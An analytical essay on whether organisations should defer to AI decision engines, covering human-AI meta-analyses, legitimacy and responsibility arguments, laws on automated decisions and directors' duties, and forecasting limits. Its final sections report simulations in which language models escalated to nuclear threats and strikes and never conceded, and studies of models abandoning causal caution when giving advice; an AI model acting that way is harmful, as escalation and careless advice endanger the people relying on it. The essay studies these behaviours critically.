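Strategic decisions usually involve more than two options, which makes the accuracy test stricter. An expert may see correctly that a recommendation is wrong and then choose another wrong option. If she finds the right replacement for a share *r* of the errors she overrules, the condition becomes

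*d*/*f* > *a*/[(1 − *a*)*r*]

The utility can choose gas, storage or waiting. An engineer who knows only that storage is wrong has to guess between the other two, so *r* is one half and the required ratios double, to 8 for the 80% system and 38 for the 95% system. When the system's advice is right, overriding it always leads to a wrong choice. The test is too strict where the second-best option is nearly as good as the best, and an expert can sometimes avoid guessing by asking for more analysis instead of naming a replacement.

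### What pooled experiments found

Few organisations know *a*, *d* or *f* for their own decisions, but many researchers have measured the end result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a supervising expert does.

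The experiments used different measures, such as the share of images participants classified correctly or the size of their forecast errors. To compare them, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores (their pooled standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If *g* is 0.23 and both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, about 59% of the better group score above the other group's average.

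The combinations performed worse on average than the better of the human or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no average human-AI synergy, which would require the combination to beat both the human and the AI alone. The combinations did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). A company that tests its decision engine only against its unaided staff will therefore tend to see an improvement, even if its staff are making the engine's decisions worse.

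The average combines opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, involving people lowered performance (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which had the same design, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI. The AI got 27 of every 100 bird pictures wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors. With the hotel reviews, they introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 reviews. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

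This pattern agrees with the combined rankings in the venture tournament, and it counts against supervision by experts whom the system outperforms. But the comparison is demanding, because an organisation can choose the better of the expert and the system only if it knows in advance which one that is. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. They measure performance on the task, not how much harm different errors do, so a check could still be worthwhile if it prevents a few disasters but causes many small mistakes.

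Most experiments also had the person and the AI each make the whole decision. Researchers assigned each party a separate part of the task beforehand in only three experiments, which averaged a *g* of 0.22, a result that was not statistically significant. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that Malone favours such a division, with AI doing background research and making predictions while people spot nuances and apply their knowledge of the context. In the same article, Vaccaro warns that many organisations may overestimate how well their current arrangements work.

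### Whether experts could learn to do better

Participants may have chosen their overrides badly because they had no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined the experimental designs in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical participant attended one session and made about 30 decisions without any practice. Participants were told whether their decisions were right in only 10 of the 74 studies.

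Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy separately for results with and without feedback. In the table, a positive *g* means that the combination did better than either party alone. A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions.

| Experimental conditions | Hedges' *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
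| Without outcome feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With outcome feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Difference between the two | 0.34 | −0.01 to 0.69 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Synergy tended to be higher with feedback, but the interval for the difference just includes zero, as does the interval for the positive synergy estimate with feedback. The difference is larger where the AI also explained its answers, but only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback.

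Berger and colleagues call the overall evidence tentative and correlational. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in some other way, such as having easier tasks. The effect kept its direction when the researchers controlled for each factor in the original meta-analysis in turn, but only an experiment could establish whether feedback caused it.

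In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided that they received informative feedback. Learning when to defer improves accuracy, but it supports the case for deferring as much as the case for a veto.

### Why strategy is a poor teacher

In 2015 the psychologists Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback reliably shows what works, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing or misleading. Weather forecasters work in a kind environment because they find out the next day whether it rained, hundreds of times a year. Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century doctor who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would get typhoid. His predictions were usually right because his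 unwashed hands were spreading the disease.

The results of strategic decisions can mislead in a similar way. A board that chooses storage will put its best managers on the project and defend its budget, so storage may succeed partly because the board chose it. After each override, the rejected option also never gets built, so there are no results from it to show whether the override was justified.

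Experts who supervise strategic decisions also see too few cases to learn from. An engineer who reviews ten major investments in her career, with a system that is right 80% of the time, will see about two bad recommendations. That is too few for her to learn to recognise them, or for the utility to estimate *d*. Call workers in Allegheny County handled many cases and could learn from what investigators found on their visits. Their success is therefore weak evidence that directors or grid engineers would know when to overrule a system.

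An organisation can partly overcome this by testing reviewers on realistic cases with planted errors. The results would give it a rough estimate of *d* and *f*, although reviewers who know they are taking a test may be more alert than usual. It could also score reviewers on short-term forecasts that feed into the decision, such as next winter's peak demand.

### An experiment with a business choice

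Few experiments have studied people using AI to make a choice that resembles a strategic one. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, showed 348 people the pitch videos of two Kickstarter projects and asked which would be more successful. One was a portable water filter bottle that raised its money, arrived on time and went on sale in shops. The other was a charging and storage device for power sockets that failed on all three counts. The participants came from an online panel, and all had held a job with responsibility for business strategy.

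The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could list the pros and cons of each project from the video. They also gave some participants only three minutes to evaluate each project.

| | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 62% correct | 66% correct |
| Limited time | 54% correct | 65% correct |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit, and the 11-point gap under time pressure might be real. The study is also a crude test of foresight because it used only one pair of projects, and anyone who happened to like water bottles got the answer right.

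The chatbot changed how people thought about the choice. With unlimited time, people who used it listed considerations for the two projects in an average of 9.4 categories, such as costs or competition, compared with 4.1 for people without it. They were not measurably more accurate, and they reported more information overload and time pressure, even when they had no deadline.

The experiment had no condition in which the AI chose alone, and the chatbot supplied considerations rather than a verdict, so it can't show whether people would have made an AI recommendation better or worse. Kanis and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves and felt less ownership of the list of pros and cons. That could matter to a director who later has to explain and defend the decision.

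## The case that goals and responsibility cannot be delegated

The claims that an AI system makes better decisions than an engineer, or that the engineer catches its errors, assume that a decision can be right or wrong. The Kickstarter study had a standard for this, since it ranked projects by the money they raised. The utility has no such standard until someone decides how much weight to give cheap power, reliable power and lower emissions. Critics of both deferring to AI and expert supervision argue that the people who will answer for this choice should make it, however well a system or a specialist predicts the results of each option.

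### The same forecasts can support any option

Suppose everyone at the utility accepts the engine's forecasts. The figures below are invented, and each is a yearly average over the life of the project.

| Option | Cost | Energy customers want but don't get | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | $100m | 1,000 MWh | 600,000 tonnes |
| Storage | $112m | 3,000 MWh | 200,000 tonnes |
| Waiting | $92m | 6,000 MWh | 300,000 tonnes |

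To rank the options, the engine needs a price for each megawatt-hour of lost supply and another for each tonne of carbon dioxide. If *k* is an option's cost, *u* the energy it fails to supply, *e* its emissions, and *v* and *c* the two prices, the best option is the one with the lowest value of

*k* + *vu* + *ce*

| Prices the board chooses | Gas | Storage | Waiting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
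| $2,000 per MWh, $20 per tonne | $114m | $122m | $110m | Waiting |
| $10,000 per MWh, $20 per tonne | $122m | $146m | $158m | Gas |
| $10,000 per MWh, $100 per tonne | $170m | $162m | $182m | Storage |

Three boards could believe the same forecasts and choose three different options without any of them making a mistake. If lost supply costs $10,000 per megawatt-hour, storage ranks above gas once the carbon price passes $80 a tonne. A more accurate engine would improve the figures in the first table, but it couldn't determine which row of the second table the board should use.

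The engineer can estimate better than anyone else in the building how often the power would go out, but neither her expertise nor the engine gives special insight into how much it is worth adding to everyone's bill to prevent outages.

Economists would object that these prices are more than opinions, because they estimate the value of reliable power by asking customers what they would pay to avoid a blackout, or by observing who buys a generator. An AI system could do the same. But poorer households can afford to pay less, so a price based on willingness to pay gives their losses less weight. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and how much weight to give the interests of people who will live near the plant in thirty years.

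The argument from values is weaker when one option is clearly better. If storage were cheaper, cleaner and more reliable than the other two, no reasonable weighting of those criteria would change the ranking, and the board would need only a good forecast. The argument matters most when the options are close and each is better at something different.

### What makes a decision legitimate

Unlike a company's board, a ministry can force its choices on people who never agreed to them. Philosophers call a public body legitimate if it has the right to do this. In the 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that governments risk their legitimacy when they rely on algorithms that citizens cannot understand.

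Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. If only good results make a decision legitimate, and some people are better at reaching good results, those people should have the authority. Estlund rejects this conclusion because the people who must obey a decision are owed reasons they can understand. Danaher applies the same reasoning to algocracy, his term for a system in which algorithms structure what people can do and know. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both, even if results improve.

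Danaher thinks that citizens subject to a tax-audit algorithm should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every line of code. A rough idea of what it does, such as that it picks out likely evaders, would not be enough. He compares this to Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so that books may sit next to kitchenware. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software.

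This is a direct objection to expert supervision. Even if specialists can understand an algorithm, ordinary citizens and the courts must take their word for it. A grid engineer who checks the engine for the public, for example, doesn't give the public any more say. Danaher concludes that human review would often replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts, which Estlund had already found illegitimate.

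Danaher accepts that such systems can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and that they may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He weighs these gains against the loss of participation and doesn't propose banning the systems. He ends pessimistically because he finds no good way to keep both the gains and participation.

Danaher's argument fits an energy ministry better than a company, because a shareholder who dislikes how a board decides can sell her shares. The utility is somewhere in between if it is the only supplier in its region, since its customers can't leave. Danaher was also writing about data-mining software that produced scores, whereas a language model can produce explanations in ordinary sentences. Those explanations would meet part of his objection if they described the actual grounds for the recommendation.

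### Who answers for a bad result

A person can fairly be blamed for a result only if she could have foreseen it and done something about it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this condition to learning machines in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. Traditionally, a manufacturer answers for a machine's defects and an operator for misusing it. Matthias argued that neither has enough control over a machine that learns, because its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its original programming. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed.

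The utility's engine might underestimate a severe winter because of a pattern in its training data. Its developer never saw the utility's records, the engineer never saw the training data, and the board saw only a summary, so each of them can truthfully say that they could not see the error.

But the board knew it was relying on something unpredictable. The owner of a dangerous animal is liable for the harm it does, and employers often have to pay for staff mistakes they could not have foreseen. A parliament could treat decision engines the same way. This would settle who pays compensation, but not whether the person paying deserved blame, which was Matthias's concern.

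People often blame whoever was closest to a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone in a 2019 article on accidents such as Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that human operators can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system and its makers, even though the operators had little control over what it did. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. Both the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators.

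Expert supervision can put the utility's engineer in this position. The board set the timetable, and by the time she opened the file, the engine had already dropped the scheme to pay factories for using less power. If there is a shortage, an inquiry will still find her signature on the review. She could fairly be held responsible for more if the utility gave her time to work through the case, access to the rejected options and the right to stop the project until she was satisfied. All of these would reduce the speed and savings the utility bought the engine for.

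### Replies from supporters of delegation

Boards and ministers already rely on experts they cannot check. A health minister who approves a vaccine can't assess the immunology, and few people think her decision is illegitimate. If she may defer to a committee of scientists, it is hard to see why she should not be allowed to defer to an AI system with a better record. Danaher answers this argument by saying that present reliance on experts is a compromise, not something to cherish, and that data-mining may widen the distance between experts and citizens.

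A better answer is that the minister has other ways to hold scientists to account. She can ask a rival for a second opinion and question the committee in person, and its members may lose their reputations or licences if they were careless. Some of this could carry over to AI. A contract could make the developer pay for errors, and a board could consult a second engine, though this helps only as far as the two make different mistakes. These measures may reduce the difference between an engine and a human adviser.

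Another reply is that people must set the goals but can delegate the means. In Britain, the government has set the inflation target since 1997, and the Bank of England has decided which interest rate will meet it. In the same way, the utility's board could choose *v* and *c* and let the engine do the rest.

This is the most promising of the replies, but a strategy has many more goals than a central bank. The engine would also need weights for jobs at an old plant, noise near the batteries and the risk that a supplier fails, and the board may not have thought about any of these. People often discover what they care about only when they see what they would have to give up. Some goals are also vague on purpose. A government may have won a majority for "clean and affordable" power because it never said how much extra it would pay for clean power.

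The utility could reduce these problems by having the engine rank the options at many prices and report where the answer changes. The board would then learn that its choice between gas and storage depends on whether it values a tonne of carbon at more than $80. It would defer to the engine on the forecasts but choose the values itself. It would still depend on the engine to list every serious option and every consequence that people care about.

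Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) goes furthest, arguing that AI could serve in directors' roles. A fiduciary must act loyally for another person's benefit, as directors must for their company. Using AI this way has some appeal because outside directors are part-time, depend on management for information and have careers to protect. An artificial director could read everything and would have no other board seats to protect.

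An AI director would have no money or reputation to lose, so a court would have to find a human to punish for a breach. Loyalty to a company doesn't determine what the company should value. The law would also have to change before an AI could serve, since Delaware requires every director to be a natural person and Australia requires an individual aged at least 18. Chief Justice Bell, the most senior judge in New South Wales, says in the 2026 lecture *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* that the assumption that directors are human beings who each bring independent judgement is now under challenge.

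### Laws that protect individuals

The best-known European rules on automated decisions protect individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A 1995 directive contained an earlier version of the rule.

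In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for companies to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve each result. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if the lender formally approves or refuses the loan.

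A household could use Article 22 if the utility's software refused it a payment plan, but it has no such right over the choice between gas and storage, even though it may pay for that choice for thirty years.

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. Under a separate article, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its use. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, and most involve decisions about individuals. They also include safety components in the supply of electricity, which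 might cover software that keeps the utility's grid stable, but an engine that only recommends investments would probably not count as high-risk.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as machinery.

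Neither of these laws covers a ministry's choice of energy policy. An older rule of administrative law in Britain and Australia comes closer. It says that an official who is given discretion by a statute must exercise it and may not simply follow someone else's orders. Courts developed the rule for officials who took orders from other people, so nobody can be sure how they would apply it to a minister who always does what an engine recommends.

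### What company law expects of directors

Company law covers strategic decisions, because directors' duties apply to everything the board decides. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on other people's advice. The advice can come from the company's officers or employees, or from anyone else whom the company chose with reasonable care, provided the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise.

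In *Brehm v Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways shareholders can defeat the defence that directors relied on an expert. Shareholders can show, for example, that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, or that the board overlooked something so obvious that no expert's advice could excuse it. Directors who lose this defence are not automatically liable, because a plaintiff usually still has to prove gross negligence. Even then, many companies' charters spare directors from paying damages.

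Delaware therefore comes close to letting a board defer, if it chooses the right person. The statute's wording fits a banker or an engineer, and it is unclear whether a court would extend it to software. If a court did, the directors would presumably have to explain why they thought the software competent at this kind of decision and how they chose it.

QLS Proctor's *The price of 'free' legal advice* (2026) describes a Delaware case involving the South Korean games company Krafton, which had bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more in contingent payments. Krafton later dismissed the studio's leaders, following a strategy from ChatGPT instead of its lawyers' advice. In March 2026 the Court of Chancery found that Krafton had breached the purchase agreement. Krafton was liable even though the strategy came from ChatGPT, but the case concerned a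 contract and did not decide when directors may rely on AI.

Under section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act, a director's reliance on advice is presumed reasonable only if she acted in good faith and independently assessed the advice. A director who adopts a recommendation without forming her own view doesn't meet the second condition. The section covers only advice from people, such as employees, professional advisers and other directors.

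The Federal Court discussed AI on boards in *ASIC v Bekier*, which it decided in March 2026. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first Australian case to do so. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, had sued eleven directors and officers of the casino operator The Star Entertainment Group over their handling of money-laundering risks. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), the court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties. It dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC did not appeal the dismissal.

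The non-executives won largely because management had withheld information from them. AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals* reports that Justice Michael Lee found they would not have known of the two executives' failings. He still criticised them for not pressing management on whether it was running the casino ethically and lawfully. The Governance Institute of Australia adds that directors may not substitute management's advice for their own examination of an important matter that is specifically the board's responsibility. Choosing a company's direction is clearly such a matter.

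Lee raised AI because a public company's board pack is often "heroically vast", as he put it in a passage that AICD's *A parable as well as a precedent* quotes. He accepted that directors could use AI to navigate the pack. The law firm Ashurst reads him as requiring that such use be transparent and subject to formal policies, and that it not replace real engagement with the papers. Sharry and colleagues similarly conclude that each director has a personal duty to judge independently, which AI can't fulfil for her.

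None of this decided the case, because nobody had accused Star's directors of misusing AI. The law firm Maddocks describes the remarks as general comments and observations. Later courts may follow them but don't have to. The ruling on reliance carries more weight. Star's directors escaped liability after people they trusted withheld information, but it isn't clear that a court would excuse directors if a decision engine had left out the same information.

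The two executives faced personal penalties of a kind that no court could impose on an engine. Bright Law's *Financial Services and Credit Case Notes June 2026* (2026) reports that the court later ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. The court ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and banned her for seven years.

In July 2026 the Supreme Court of New South Wales decided *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, in which two directors had taken ChatGPT's advice. They ran Lanmar, a Canberra engineering and consulting firm owned equally by three companies, with a third director, Drew Landes. Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* says that the two thought Landes was not doing enough work and asked the chatbot how to force him out, and that it wrongly treated a dispute between directors as a matter of employment law. Sladen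 Legal's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* explains that the court found their conduct oppressed a fellow shareholder, which the Corporations Act forbids. Australasian Lawyer gives the remedy as an order that the directors sell the company, while Sladen Legal refers to a sale of shares on the open market.

Who controls a company is a strategic matter, so this judgment is closer to the utility's position than the European rules are. But the court applied the ordinary law of oppression rather than creating a special rule for AI, and under that law the two directors would have been in trouble whoever had advised them.

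Together, the Delaware and Australian rules on reliance may push boards towards expert supervision for the wrong reason. A board that adopts an engine's recommendation directly has no clear protection. If its engineer reviews the recommendation and presents it as her own advice, the directors can say they relied on a competent employee. The engineer is then responsible for an analysis she may not have been able to check.

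If good engines become common, a director who ignored one might also have to justify that choice, because Australian law measures directors against what a reasonable person would do in the company's circumstances. Bell agrees that boards can no longer avoid AI altogether. Companies have said little publicly about the limits they set on boards' use of AI. In April 2026, Bell's researchers checked the board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies, and none mentioned generative AI.

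### Justifying a system before adopting it

A law that requires human oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work. Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and the manuals of some American risk-assessment tools. Many allow an agency to use an algorithm if a person supervises it or makes the final decision. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines the word. Green reviewed the research and concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, partly because of automation bias. Oversight then makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and it moves responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

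Green's clearest example is *State v Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a tool that isn't allowed to change any has no purpose. A company has the same problem if it praises its AI system for outperforming the staff and then reassures regulators that the staff make every decision.

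Better supervisors would not fully answer his objection. If an agency uses an algorithm for something unjust, reviewers who correct all its errors help the agency carry out the injustice more accurately and make it harder to oppose. Similarly, the utility's engine could perfectly carry out a goal that nobody had the authority to set.

Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It would also have to show that the planned oversight works, through experiments with lay people and then with the practitioners who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

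Whether an algorithm is suitable depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make a pure prediction largely alone, and he agrees with supporters of deferring that too much human involvement could make the result worse. When a decision must balance a prediction against other considerations, he would keep people in charge and use the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps them. The utility's forecast of peak demand is a pure prediction, but the choice between gas and storage requires balancing that forecast against other considerations.

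His view of supervision may be too pessimistic. In Grimon and Mills's later trial, social workers who could consult a risk score protected children better than those who could not. But that trial is also the kind of evidence he asks for, since it tested the tool in the setting where the county used it. Supporters of deferring can object that he puts the burden of proof on the algorithm and lets human judgement continue untested, even where it is worse.

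His proposal is also harder to apply to strategy. A utility makes too few large investments to run an experiment on them, and a private company has no city council to approve its plans, although a regulated one may have to defend them at a public hearing. The utility could still give a written justification, which would have to state the prices it put on lost supply and carbon, who chose them, and how much they would have to change before the engine recommended something else.

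## Whether forecasting skill carries over to strategic choice

The case for deferring rests largely on forecasting contests, in which organisers set the questions, entrants predict the answers and nobody has to act on the predictions. The utility's board must act, and even with settled goals it needs more from its AI system than a good forecast for each option. The evidence that AI systems can meet those other needs is much more mixed.

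### What a forecaster doesn't have to do

Strategic choice involves coming up with options before ranking them. The models in the venture tournament received a finished list of projects, but the utility's engine has to draw up its own list and may leave out a good option, as it did with the factory scheme. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, argue that language models tend to give fashionable advice rather than advice that fits the case. An engine with this tendency would mostly propose what other utilities are already discussing.

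A forecaster can also rely on a pattern without knowing what causes it. Suppose towns with large batteries have fewer blackouts. This helps predict where blackouts will happen. But if those towns also have newer power lines, the lines may be the reason, and a utility that installs batteries on an old network could see less benefit than it expected.

Language models can distinguish correlation from causation but often don't when someone wants advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six scenarios in which the figures showed a correlation but did not establish a cause. When the question invited academic scrutiny, the models declined to infer a cause in 92% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. When the question asked for practical advice, they declined in only 7% to 18%. A short follow-up asking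 them to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in at least 71% of cases. A board could ask the same follow-up if it knew one was needed.

Other people also respond to a decision. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but battery suppliers may raise their prices once they learn that the utility has committed to storage. Some decisions also have no close precedent. If no utility has relied on batteries to supply a similar region through a winter, neither the engine nor the engineer has much to extrapolate from.

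Because of these difficulties, a good forecasting record is incomplete evidence about how well a system would choose. Human experts face them too, so this does not show that people should decide instead.

### How the more accurate forecaster can do worse

Forecasting records can also mislead when a few errors do far more damage than the others. Suppose the utility decides each autumn whether to buy reserve power. The reserve costs $1m, and a severe winter without it causes $40m of blackout damage. Ten winters in a hundred are severe, and the utility buys the reserve whenever its forecaster predicts one.

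| Over 100 winters | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe winters predicted | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mild winters predicted | 90 of 90 | 75 of 90 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 85% |
| Spent on reserves | $6m | $25m |
| Damage from blackouts | $160m | $0 |
| Total cost | $166m | $25m |

A is right far more often than B, but all four of its errors occur in severe winters. B has 15 false alarms, which cost only $1m each. B is the better adviser whenever an unprepared severe winter costs more than 4.75 times as much as the reserve. When a missed severe winter costs much more than a false alarm, a cautious engineer's veto can also be justified even if it lowers accuracy.

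A should give probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. The utility should then buy the reserve whenever the chance of a severe winter exceeds 2.5%, because above that point the expected loss from a $40m shortfall is more than the reserve's $1m price. Good tournaments do score probabilities, but the errors that matter most may barely change the scores. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of a severe winter is 5% and the forecaster says 1%, the expected score worsens by only (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the utility then doesn't buy the reserve, and its expected cost that year doubles from $1m to $2m.

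### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

Simulated international crises involve opponents who adapt, few precedents and catastrophic losses. Two studies from 2024, both involving researchers at Stanford University, put early language models into such simulations. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), one found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The other found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

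Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time.

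Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. A side could also win early by building a large enough lead. To represent accidents, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a model's nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended.

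The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. They received a description of each action but not its number on the ladder.

| Part of the ladder | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | Symbolic gestures, withdrawal, complete surrender |
| Status quo | 1 | Return of all forces to their positions before the crisis |
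| Conventional pressure | 11 | Diplomatic protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | Nuclear threats, a test explosion, a limited strike |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | Strikes on homeland bases, threats against cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game, and both sides did so in 95% of games. The share of games that reached the level Payne classes as tactical nuclear use was also 95%, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The figure for tactical use covers every action from a limited strike upwards, including two that are threats rather than strikes, so it may overstate how often the models used a weapon.

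Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, after choosing an action one step below it in one case and three steps below it in the other. The paper's results attribute both escalations to simulated accidents, but a few of its footnotes describe them as GPT-5.2's choices.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating action any of them took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which they did 45 times (6.9% of all choices).

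Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seldom reached the tactical nuclear level and lost all four of its games against the other models. When it faced a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some of them more threatening, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have misjudged how it behaves.

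The models that forecast more accurately also won more games. Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next action were off by an average of 85 points on the hidden scale, which runs up to 1,000, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Each model played twelve games against the other two, and Claude won eight, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four. Forecasting skill may therefore have helped, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

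But Claude lost four of its six games under deadlines. In one, it was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as a sign of weakness and predicted a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic attack instead and won. Like forecaster A, Claude had the best average but made a mistake where it did the most damage.

### How much the crisis games prove

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. The winner was whoever gained territory, regardless of how many people would have died. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, so a model that made concessions would usually have lost territory. Threats of strategic attack gained little territory until one side had gone as far as tactical nuclear use, which rewarded going that far. In one scenario, the leaders were told that success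 "requires decisive nuclear action".

A model that chose nuclear weapons may therefore have been playing the game well. No people played it, so nobody knows whether they would have shown more restraint under the same rules. This weakens the evidence that the models are reckless, but it does little to reassure an organisation that gives an engine its goals as numbers. The utility's engine could likewise leave out any harm that the board forgot to include.

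Panda and Reddie (2026), who both study nuclear crises through wargames, object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models are not really wargames. They argue that wargames are meant to reveal how people judge and reason under pressure. Games between models provide information only about models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how human leaders would behave. The objection matters less to someone deciding whether to take a model's advice, because that person needs to know how models behave.

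Panda and Reddie also think the escalation was predictable. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public writing would absorb this slant. Panda and Reddie offer this explanation as plausible but untested. If it is right, a model's business advice could have a similar slant, since companies publicise their bold successes more than the projects they dropped.

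They also say that at least one side made nuclear signals in 95% of Payne's games. In Payne's paper, at least one side did so in every game, and both sides did in 95% of them.

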